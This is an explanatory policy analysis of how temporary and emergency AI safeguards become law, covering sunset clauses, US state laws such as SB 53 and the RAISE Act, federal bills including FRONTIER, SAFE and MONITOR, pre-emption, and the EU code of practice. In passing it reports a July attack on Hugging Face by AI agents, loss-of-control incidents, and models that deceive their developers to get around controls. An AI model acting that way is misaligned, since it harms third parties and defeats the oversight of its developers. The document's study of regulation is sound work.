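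US export controls show how an emergency declaration can temporarily replace an expired law. The statute behind the controls lapsed repeatedly, and presidents declared six emergencies between 1983 and 2001 to keep the regulations in force. The last one sustained them for 17 years, until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. Much of today's control over AI chips rests on that Act. The stopgap did lead to a statute, but it also spared Congress the pressure that a lapse in the controls would have created. Presidents have kept renewing the 2001 emergency since 2018, partly because a few provisions of the old statute still depend on it.

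### Powers that lapsed before a replacement was ready

A measure can also expire when most members of Congress want to keep it. On 15 March 2020 three surveillance powers expired. One let the FBI obtain business records in national security investigations, another let it keep monitoring a suspect who changed phones, and the third let it monitor suspected terrorists with no known link to a foreign group. The House had passed a renewal days earlier, and the Senate passed an amended version in May by 80 votes to 16. Trump then threatened a veto, and House leaders withdrew the bill. Congress did not restore the three powers when it next renewed a major surveillance law, in 2024.

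After the deadline, the FBI could still use the powers in investigations already under way and for crimes already committed. It also fell back on an older, narrower power to get records. An AI law could include a similar clause letting inspectors finish any inspection under way on the last day.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has had a more complicated fate. It protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of a cyber threat with one another or with the government. That makes it useful to AI companies whose lawyers worry about meetings with rivals, though it doesn't cover agreements to slow down. Congress gave the law ten years and has since extended it three times, each time for less than a year:

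| Expiry date | What followed |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Lapsed for six weeks |
| 30 January 2026 | Lapsed for a few days |
| 30 September 2026 | Extended in a stopgap spending bill |
| 11 December 2026 | In force as of 5 December, with no long-term renewal |

Few members oppose the law itself. A House committee unanimously backed renewal to 2035, and a senator has sponsored two bipartisan bills that would do the same. But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, refuses to allow a long-term extension without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

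Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. The effect may be modest partly because protection for information already shared survives a lapse, as Mayer Brown (2025) pointed out. A short renewal may do little to bring back a company that has stopped sharing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) notes that repeated short renewals make it difficult for companies to plan.

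Treaties can run out in the same way, as the 1972 US–Soviet interim agreement on strategic arms did in 1977 with no successor ready.

### Whether expiry dates lead to real review

Scholars disagree about sunset clauses partly because they study different laws. The law professor Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that sunset clauses suit newly recognised risks, because legislators can learn from experience before they decide again. Rebecca Kysar's *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) gave a much less hopeful account of sunset clauses in the US tax code, where they made tax cuts look cheaper in official budgets and gave politicians a regular occasion to collect donations from whoever wanted a renewal. AI companies also have plenty of money to spend when safeguards come up for renewal.

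American states ran the largest trial of expiry dates. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which would close agencies unless legislators renewed them. About 35 other states followed within a few years. Roughly a third later repealed or suspended their laws because the reviews took a lot of work and seldom closed an important agency. Texas kept its law and has abolished dozens of agencies. But in 2017 its lieutenant governor held up a bill that would have kept the state medical board open, to force a special session on unrelated measures.

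Expiry dates in security laws have a mixed record. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set an end date for 16 surveillance provisions. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent but also ordered audits, which soon uncovered serious misuse of a related FBI power. Congress then extended the power over business records several times while most of the public did not know it was being used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the next expiry date, in June 2015, helped reformers to end it.

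Requiring votes to renew temporary powers may do little by itself to limit them. Britain's Coronavirus Act gave members of Parliament a vote every six months on its temporary powers. At the first vote, in September 2020, they had 90 minutes for debate and could only keep or reject all the powers together. They kept them by 330 votes to 24. But Canada's House of Commons refused to renew two counterterrorism powers in 2007, when the government had no majority and the opposition could defeat it. A later Parliament brought the powers back in 2013.

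These are mostly case studies, so they can't establish how often an expiry date changes a law. They suggest that an expiry date helps most when legislators have new information and opponents of a simple renewal have enough votes to bargain. Neither condition held for the latest renewals of the 2015 cyber law. In February Congress changed only the expiry date, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* reports, although Daniel thinks the law would benefit from new definitions that cover distillation attacks on AI models. A sunset clause for an AI law would be more useful if it came with audits published a few months before the deadline.

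Expiry dates also affect whether a law passes. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel studied bills in the US Congress of 2007–08 and found that those with a sunset clause were more likely to pass. A legislator who doubts a measure can more easily accept it for six months than indefinitely.

### A six-month limit on training, written two ways

Suppose Congress passes a law that, from 1 March 2027, bars US companies from training any model with more than 10^27 operations. One company had planned to start a larger run that day and finish it on 1 July. Suppose also that the company's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, and that the run uses only the chips the company has when it begins.

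If Congress has not passed a replacement by 1 September, the first version of the law expires automatically, while the second switches to a milder rule for 18 months. That rule lets a company go above the limit once an outside auditor has approved its security and internal controls and 30 days have passed since it notified the regulator.

| | Automatic expiry | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| March to August 2027 | No runs above the limit | No runs above the limit |
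| Who gains if Congress does nothing | Companies that want no rule | Supporters of the milder rule |
| 1 September 2027 | All restrictions end | Audit and notice rule begins |
| Earliest start of the delayed run | 1 September | 1 October, if it passes the audit |
| Expected finish | Around 1 November | Late November |
| 1 March 2029 | Nothing left to expire | Milder rule ends unless renewed |

If the six-month ban expires automatically, it delays the model by only four months, because the company restarts with twice as many chips and finishes in half the time. Its rivals can all start on the same day. The regulator can no longer demand new records, but it can still pursue companies that broke the limit before the ban expired. A general US statute preserves penalties incurred under a temporary law unless that law provides otherwise.

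The default rule adds less than a month to the delay in this example. Its main benefit is that nobody can begin a larger run without an audit. It also gives a company that finds the audits too burdensome a reason to support a replacement, because the company now needs Congress to act. Under the first version, it only has to find someone to block a replacement, and the cyber law shows that a single committee chair may be enough.

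If there were too few qualified auditors, the milder rule could become a ban that Congress never meant to continue. The drafters could avoid this by letting a run go ahead if no auditor is available or the regulator misses its deadline, but the rule would then have little force if the regulator were slow or underfunded. The 18-month end date creates another abrupt change, though with more time to prepare for it.

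A default rule would probably also be harder to pass, since members who would vote for a six-month limit may not want to risk two years of regulation. It is constitutionally sound in one respect, because it wouldn't rely on the kind of legislative veto that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. Congress and the president would have approved the fallback in advance. Congress could instead keep the automatic expiry and guarantee a vote on renewal before the deadline, so that a committee chair couldn't keep the bill from reaching a vote. The National Emergencies Act has a similar fast procedure, which helped to produce the votes in 2019. However, each chamber can change its own rules, and members could still vote against renewal.

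Letting the president extend the limit by notice would be the easiest way to prevent a gap, but it is hard to recommend because presidents have used such notices to keep the Iran emergency in force for 47 years.

### Emergency powers and civil liberties

The civil-liberties objection is that a government will use emergency powers for unrelated purposes and then keep them. Goitein (2025) of the Brennan Center, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, calls emergency rule "a hallmark of authoritarian regimes" and warns that leaders may exploit or invent crises. In a chapter abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), the law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many US emergency powers have become "near-blank checks". A declared emergency can give the president access to more than 130 statutory provisions, some of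 which apply to communications networks and bank accounts.

Power over AI raises extra concerns because people use AI to read, write and seek advice. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June, ordinary users lost access the same evening. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors must also check what a company's chips are doing, and some of those chips process customers' private conversations. An official could use the same access to look for critics of the government.

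Proposed safeguards mostly shorten the time an emergency can last. EconoTimes reports that Braver and Somin would end a declared emergency after 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, unless Congress passed a law to continue it. The Brennan Center would allow 30 days. Somin would also have judges examine whether sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act respond to a real threat. Courts now often treat a challenge to the declaration itself as a political question that they shouldn't decide. Diamond wants judges to examine more closely how agencies use these powers, for instance by holding hearings on the evidence and checking whether the stated reason is a pretext. He points out that in January 2026 Trump renewed an energy emergency for a year without further explanation.

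Short deadlines would have stopped many emergencies that have lasted for decades, but they would also end useful measures whenever Congress was deadlocked. Congress can pass a law within weeks, as it did in March 2020, yet it has failed for more than fourteen months to settle the future of a cyber law with broad support. A possible compromise for AI is to let a restriction on training lapse after 30 days unless Congress votes to extend it, while duties to keep records and report incidents continue for a year. Companies could then resume training, and officials would still have the evidence they need to ask for a new limit. The law would also have to bar the president from declaring the same emergency again on the same facts, or the 30 days could restart indefinitely. To protect customers' conversations, it could limit inspectors to job logs unless a judge approved a wider search.

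## From interim measures to statute in the United States

A temporary safeguard can lapse without much harm if a lasting law is ready to replace it. In the United States, such a law can come about in three main ways. Congress can write into statute a framework that the executive branch set up on its own authority. A state legislature can turn something companies already do into a legal duty. Congress can also add a provision to a larger bill that it has to pass.

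Congress has put an executive AI programme into statute before. Trump started a national AI research effort by executive order in 2019, and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 gave much of it a legal basis. The government's testing centre, CAISI, has no statute of its own, so each administration decides what it does. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act that would have given it one. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, moved it out of NIST and put it in charge of a new system of outside audits.

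The 2020 Act became law as part of that year's defence bill. Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for more than sixty years, so members try to attach bills that would not otherwise get a vote. The Export Control Reform Act passed this way in 2018. Attached bills can also become law despite a presidential veto, as the 2020 Act did when Trump vetoed the defence bill over unrelated provisions and Congress overrode him.

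The drawback is that a few committee leaders settle the final text in private and tend to drop anything that might endanger the bill. In late 2025 House Republican leaders tried to add a ban on state AI laws but gave up when members of both parties objected. In early December 2026 Congress was weighing stricter chip controls for that year's bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. Chip controls are close to the bill's usual subject, but a licensing system for AI models would be much harder to attach.

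### How a company policy became state law

The states have gone further than Congress, for example by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. It tied safety measures to levels of capability. For instance, a model able to help build a biological weapon would require stronger security before the company developed it further. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months. In Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded companies around the world to promise to publish their own, though nobody could enforce the promise.

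California's first attempt at a law went well beyond what companies were doing. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on auditors and operators of computing clusters. Newsom then commissioned a group of experts to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles for new bills without endorsing a particular one. State legislators moved from liability towards transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes. In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, by the same state senator as SB 1047.

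SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the danger, how it protects the model's weights, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, started out stricter. An early version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required outside audits. Legislators removed both provisions, along with protection for whistleblowers, and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent.

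| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | February 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must publish a framework | Companies that signed | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | The same group |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
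| Outside audit | Not required | Company must disclose whether it used one | Company must disclose whether it used one |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Google's late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the difference a statute makes. SB 53 requires such a report by the day of release, so the same delay today would be a clear violation, and California's attorney general could sue over it. The $1 million fine would still be small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

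SB 53 is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect. At Seoul, the companies promised not to go ahead with a model whose risks exceeded their own limits. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but a company that wants to take a larger risk can first loosen that framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53's incident reporting rules also have gaps. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and July's attack on Hugging Face caused neither. OpenAI might have had to report it under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. But the deadline runs from the day the company discovers an incident, and OpenAI was slow to discover the attack.

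*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares SB 53, RAISE and several other state bills. It concludes that the most demanding bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. It also suggests that very few companies meet the thresholds. In May 2026, Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. Anthropic had no model on the list, yet it had already published a framework to comply with SB 53.

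States have since started to ask for more than companies had volunteered. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires outside audits. On 18 November, California released recommendations for safety standards that the state would set, with the possibility of emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. In June, CSIS had found that shutdown requirements had lost support and that none of the newer state bills included one. The Hugging Face attack seems to have revived the idea within weeks.

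### The federal bills of 2026

In July, Obernolte and Trahan replaced the frontier-model parts of their June draft with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its duties increase with the size of the company. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. Large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A company with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a government licence and the right to see the company's records at any time.

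Much of the July bill comes from state law. According to its summary, large developers would have to "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework, which is nearly the same wording as California's SB 53. But the bill's penalties are heavier because they accumulate daily. A safety report published three weeks late could cost a developer $21 million, compared with $1 million in California. The bill would also treat loss of control as a reportable incident whether or not anyone was hurt.

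The July bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary finding, then a 90-day final order based on a written one. Renewing the order after those 135 days would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

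This procedure would address several weaknesses of existing law. It would clearly authorize the government to stop a training run, which no statute now does. Requiring a new finding for each renewal should make it harder for orders to continue out of habit, as national emergencies have. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer send a private export-control letter for that reason, as it did to Anthropic in June, but it could still send one for another reason, such as foreign espionage.

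It is less clear when the secretary could use the power. The Hugging Face attack caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so an order would have had to be based on what the same agents might do next. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that this was speculation, and officials would have had very little time to gather evidence from outside the company.

Trahan published a revised version of the bill on 19 November. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act. They promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December a full discussion draft was available, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced another bill, the MONITOR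 Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compared all three.

SAFE relies most on government staff. Federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable if their models harmed others without being told to. Hugging Face could therefore have sued OpenAI. MONITOR would require a licence before release but leave testing to private assessors. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The revised FRONTIER Act also uses private assessors, and it sets no federal safety standard that models must meet.

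| | Testing duty | Access | Enforcement | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private assessors review the largest developers | Continuing | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order (July text) | July text displaced state frontier laws; November text keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests models before internal or public use | Continuing, inside the company | Civil penalties, emergency halts, power to block release, liability | Keeps stronger laws |
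| MONITOR Act | Private assessors test models before release | Before the licence decision | No release without approval | Keeps stronger laws |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department tests models before deployment | Until the model meets the criteria | At least $1 million a day | No pre-emption |

The last of these, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is the oldest. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it ten months before the Hugging Face attack. It would keep an advanced system off the market until the system met safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The regulator would be the Energy Department, which already has cleared scientists and secure computers because it runs the laboratories that design US nuclear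 weapons. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base later regulation, so it would be a kind of interim measure.

Senator Mark Warner's bill would give the government 45 days of access to a model, compared with a maximum of 30 days under Executive Order 14409. A longer period allows more thorough testing, but 45 days is most of the roughly seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead. Embedded evaluators partly avoid this problem because they can begin work while the company is still training the model.

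Two other proposals focus on stopping AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut a model down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying such an order. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*.

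The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is by far the most restrictive. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the magazine Reason, objects that existing systems would break the law. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

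Amodei's five principles for legislation offer a way to compare how much each bill covers. FRONTIER provides for risk assessments and for testing and auditing, and its assessors are fairly close to embedded evaluators. SAFE covers those three at least in part, along with pacing and limits on recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could probably also use them to limit compute for capabilities research, in a way like the one the AI Futures Project proposes.

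Embedded evaluators have moved from company practice to bill text unusually fast. Anthropic committed to them in September. On September 13, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that a law should require them of every company. SAFE's draft text appeared less than three months later. The safety framework took more than two years to get from Anthropic's website to a law in force, and the other safeguards in the new bills may take as long.

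### The dispute over pre-emption

Under pre-emption, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. A federal law can instead act as a floor, setting requirements that every company must meet while letting states demand more.

A president can't displace a state law by executive order, so Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws worked indirectly. It created a task force to challenge those laws in court and raised the prospect of withholding some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. The lawsuits face an obstacle in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law on pork merely because it forced farmers in other states to change how they raised pigs. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later in December 2025. In March 2026 the White House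 asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws it considered cumbersome.

Congress has been moving in the other direction, and each new proposal has displaced less:

| Proposal | State laws displaced | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Most laws that regulate AI | 10 years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on how companies develop AI models | 3 years |
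| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | No end date in the sponsors' summary |
| Revised FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR, November–December 2026 | None stronger than the federal law | – |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban from the 2025 budget bill. The June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. The July clause was narrower, but it directly targeted SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works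 on AI auditing, welcomed the change in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining pre-emption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that AI is a national market and that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules. Obernolte argues for FRONTIER partly on the grounds that small companies could spend their time on technology instead of red tape (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Some state laws do burden small companies. California's law on training data, for example, has no size threshold, so it applies to a start-up as well as to Google (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026). Supporters can also argue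 that a state has no intelligence agencies and is poorly equipped to judge a threat to national security.

OpenAI has suggested a compromise that it calls "reverse federalism". As the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan, Congress would first write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal statute and only then bar the states from regulating frontier models. Companies would get a single rule, and nobody would lose an existing protection. But Congress would have to agree on every later improvement.

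The main argument against replacing state laws with a federal one is that the federal law could be weaker. The states passed frontier safety laws while Congress passed none. If a weak federal law had replaced them in 2025, no state could have responded to the incidents of 2026. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute urged senators not to remove strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". CSIS adds that a federal law should draw on the states' experiments instead of treating them as an obstacle.

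For frontier models, the complaint about conflicting rules is so far fairly weak. California's and New York's laws cover the same few large companies and require much the same documents. Where the laws differ, a company can comply with both, for example by meeting the shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The complaint would be much stronger if states set their own safety standards, as the November recommendations in California propose. Two states could then require incompatible tests of the same model, or one could forbid a release that another allowed. Congress could limit pre-emption to such conflicts and leave states free to require disclosure and impose penalties.

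### Whether a statute would fix immature standards in place

A second objection to both federal and state laws is that nobody yet knows how to test a frontier model properly, so a law passed now might require companies to use poor methods for years. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that some of the evaluation and audit methods OpenAI's plan depends on don't yet exist. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

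Thresholds are the easiest part to get wrong, as SB 1047's cost limit showed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating companies instead of models, much as financial regulators supervise whole banks, not only individual loans. FRONTIER partly follows this approach by basing its higher tiers on a company's revenue and spending.

The usual answer is to put the duty in the statute and let an agency fill in the details. FRONTIER does this, but two features of the July version may cause problems. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. Raising them would exempt models that turned out to be harmless, but it wouldn't bring a cheap but capable model like DeepSeek's under the bill. The department would also have only 180 days to write its main rules, about half as long as the fastest rule in GAO's 2009 sample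 took. Congress could add a fallback for a missed deadline, as it did for hazardous waste in 1984.

The July bill also requires assessors to judge whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is difficult because assessors can't measure that risk with any confidence, and a company can nearly always describe large benefits. The wording might let a very useful model pass with weaker safeguards than a less useful one.

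SAFE's emergency power would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months, which allows time for standards to develop. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. At the recent pace, the leading model would change about 11 times in those 18 months.

Some duties in these bills are closer to ready than others. Companies have published safety frameworks for three years and have begun to report incidents under SB 53, so Congress could require both now at little risk. Audits are newer, but the Illinois law and the auditors that companies must hire by the end of December should soon provide experience. Numerical limits on risk are far from ready. A sensible statute could therefore require frameworks and incident reports immediately, phase in audits, and let an agency set limits later, with a date by which Congress must review the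 results. Emergency powers can't wait for perfect tests, but they need a trigger that officials can recognise in time.

### Why Congress had passed none of these bills by early December

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act, where he hoped to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face attack (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

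In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September the bill looked only days away (Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By the 29th the talks had stalled. Both senators said that the committee would not act before the November election, and Cruz told Semafor that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day, an objection blocked a request to move AI legislation forward. Senators can skip the usual steps only if nobody objects.

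Trump and the company leaders signed their Accord the same day. The talks had already stalled by the morning of the ceremony, though critics who say voluntary agreements take the place of law might still point to the coincidence. The Accord may have reduced the pressure to restart the talks.

Committees also compete for control of the subject. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that House leaders sent FRONTIER to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. A bill's choice of regulator affects which committees will oversee the subject afterwards, so a chair has little reason to help a bill that would hand it to another committee. FRONTIER, SAFE and MONITOR would give the power to the Commerce Department, Hawley and Blumenthal would give it to the Energy Department, and Lieu would give it to Homeland Security.

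Pre-emption made all of this harder, because it was what the administration most wanted from a federal law and what safety groups most opposed. Trahan dropped it in November, which removed the safety groups' main objection but also the administration's main reason to support the bill. Obernolte, who had led the July bill with her, is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. SAFE is the only one of the three recent bills with sponsors from both parties, and it has only one Republican sponsor. A bipartisan AI safety caucus that formed on 19 November could recruit more (Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*).

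### What changes in January 2027

Every bill that hasn't passed dies when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then take control, choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote, which should help Trahan, Jacobs and Beyer in the House. Cruz will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee.

The new chairs will also be able to issue subpoenas, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings. A committee could subpoena the secret framework that the White House uses to test frontier models, or OpenAI's records of what its staff noticed in May. Legislators who want to make voluntary testing a legal duty may find this the quickest way to learn how it has worked.

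But Democrats can't make law alone. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and until January 2029 Trump can veto whatever passes. Some form of pre-emption may therefore return as a condition of his signature, even though the bills Democrats now favour leave it out.

A defence bill is still the most likely way around a deadlock, and the next one will probably not pass until December 2027. If SAFE became law as part of that bill, with its present timetable, the commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most of the other safeguards would not begin until June 2029, under the next president.

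## How the European Union, China and other states turn interim rules into law

The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024, before experts agreed on how to test or secure a frontier model, and then asked outside experts to write an interim code that filled in the details. Congress has been working in the opposite order, trying to turn company practice into a statute. China put binding rules on chatbots into force within four months in 2023 but has yet to pass an AI law.

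### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021 mainly to regulate uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. ChatGPT came out while the bill was being negotiated, and legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to imposing untested rules on these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" in the meantime. The final compromise put broad duties in the statute and left the details to a code of practice that companies could choose to sign.

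The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

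Legislators allowed nine months for writing the EU's code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, publishing three drafts after an opening meeting with nearly 1,000 participants. They finished on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began. They could overrule objections, whereas a standards committee needs consensus. An industry association complained of "a disproportionate burden" (IPWatchdog, *EU Publishes Code of Practice*, 2025). Twenty-six companies signed at first, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

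The code is soft law backed by a statute. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, though the Commission may still disagree. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 53*). The Commission has said that it will generally trust signatories more, and it can reduce their fines. A company that left the EU code would still have every duty in the Act, whereas one that left the White House Accord would have no remaining obligation to the government.

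The code and the Accord have some provisions in common. Under the code, companies should give named people responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring that work and providing assurance that it is adequate, which is close to the Accord's four layers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns the code's version into a detailed checklist. Nobody has yet published one for the Accord.

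The code also fits July's attack on Hugging Face better than California's law does, because it gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, even if no one was hurt. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. No court has ruled on how this applies, but OpenAI could argue that it excludes the internal research model behind most of the attack. The Commission could reply that other models were also involved, and that signatories to the code are expected to manage risk throughout development.

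### What the digital omnibus changed

The original Act gave the Commission two ways to go beyond a voluntary code. It could approve the code through an implementing act, a measure that a committee of member states votes on, and so give it "general validity" across the EU. The Act didn't define this term, but it most likely meant that every developer, including those that had refused to sign, would have had to follow the code to comply with the Act. The Commission could also write its own common rules if the code was not ready by August 2025 or if the Commission's AI Office found it inadequate.

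The EU removed the first option in July 2026, in amendments known as the digital omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the codes have "limited legal effect" and so do not strictly need formal approval. The second option remains, as the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* shows. But the experts finished the code in time, and the Commission judged it adequate. Imposing common rules now would first require the AI Office to find the code inadequate, although companies have relied on it for more than a year.

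The EU therefore no longer has a direct way to make this code binding on everyone. It would have to replace the code with common rules or a technical standard, or amend the Act again. The change is defensible, because companies would probably fight harder to weaken a code that might become compulsory, and general validity could have shut out better methods while the science of testing is immature. The drawback is that a company such as Meta can stay outside the code indefinitely, and officials must assess its alternative measures case by case.

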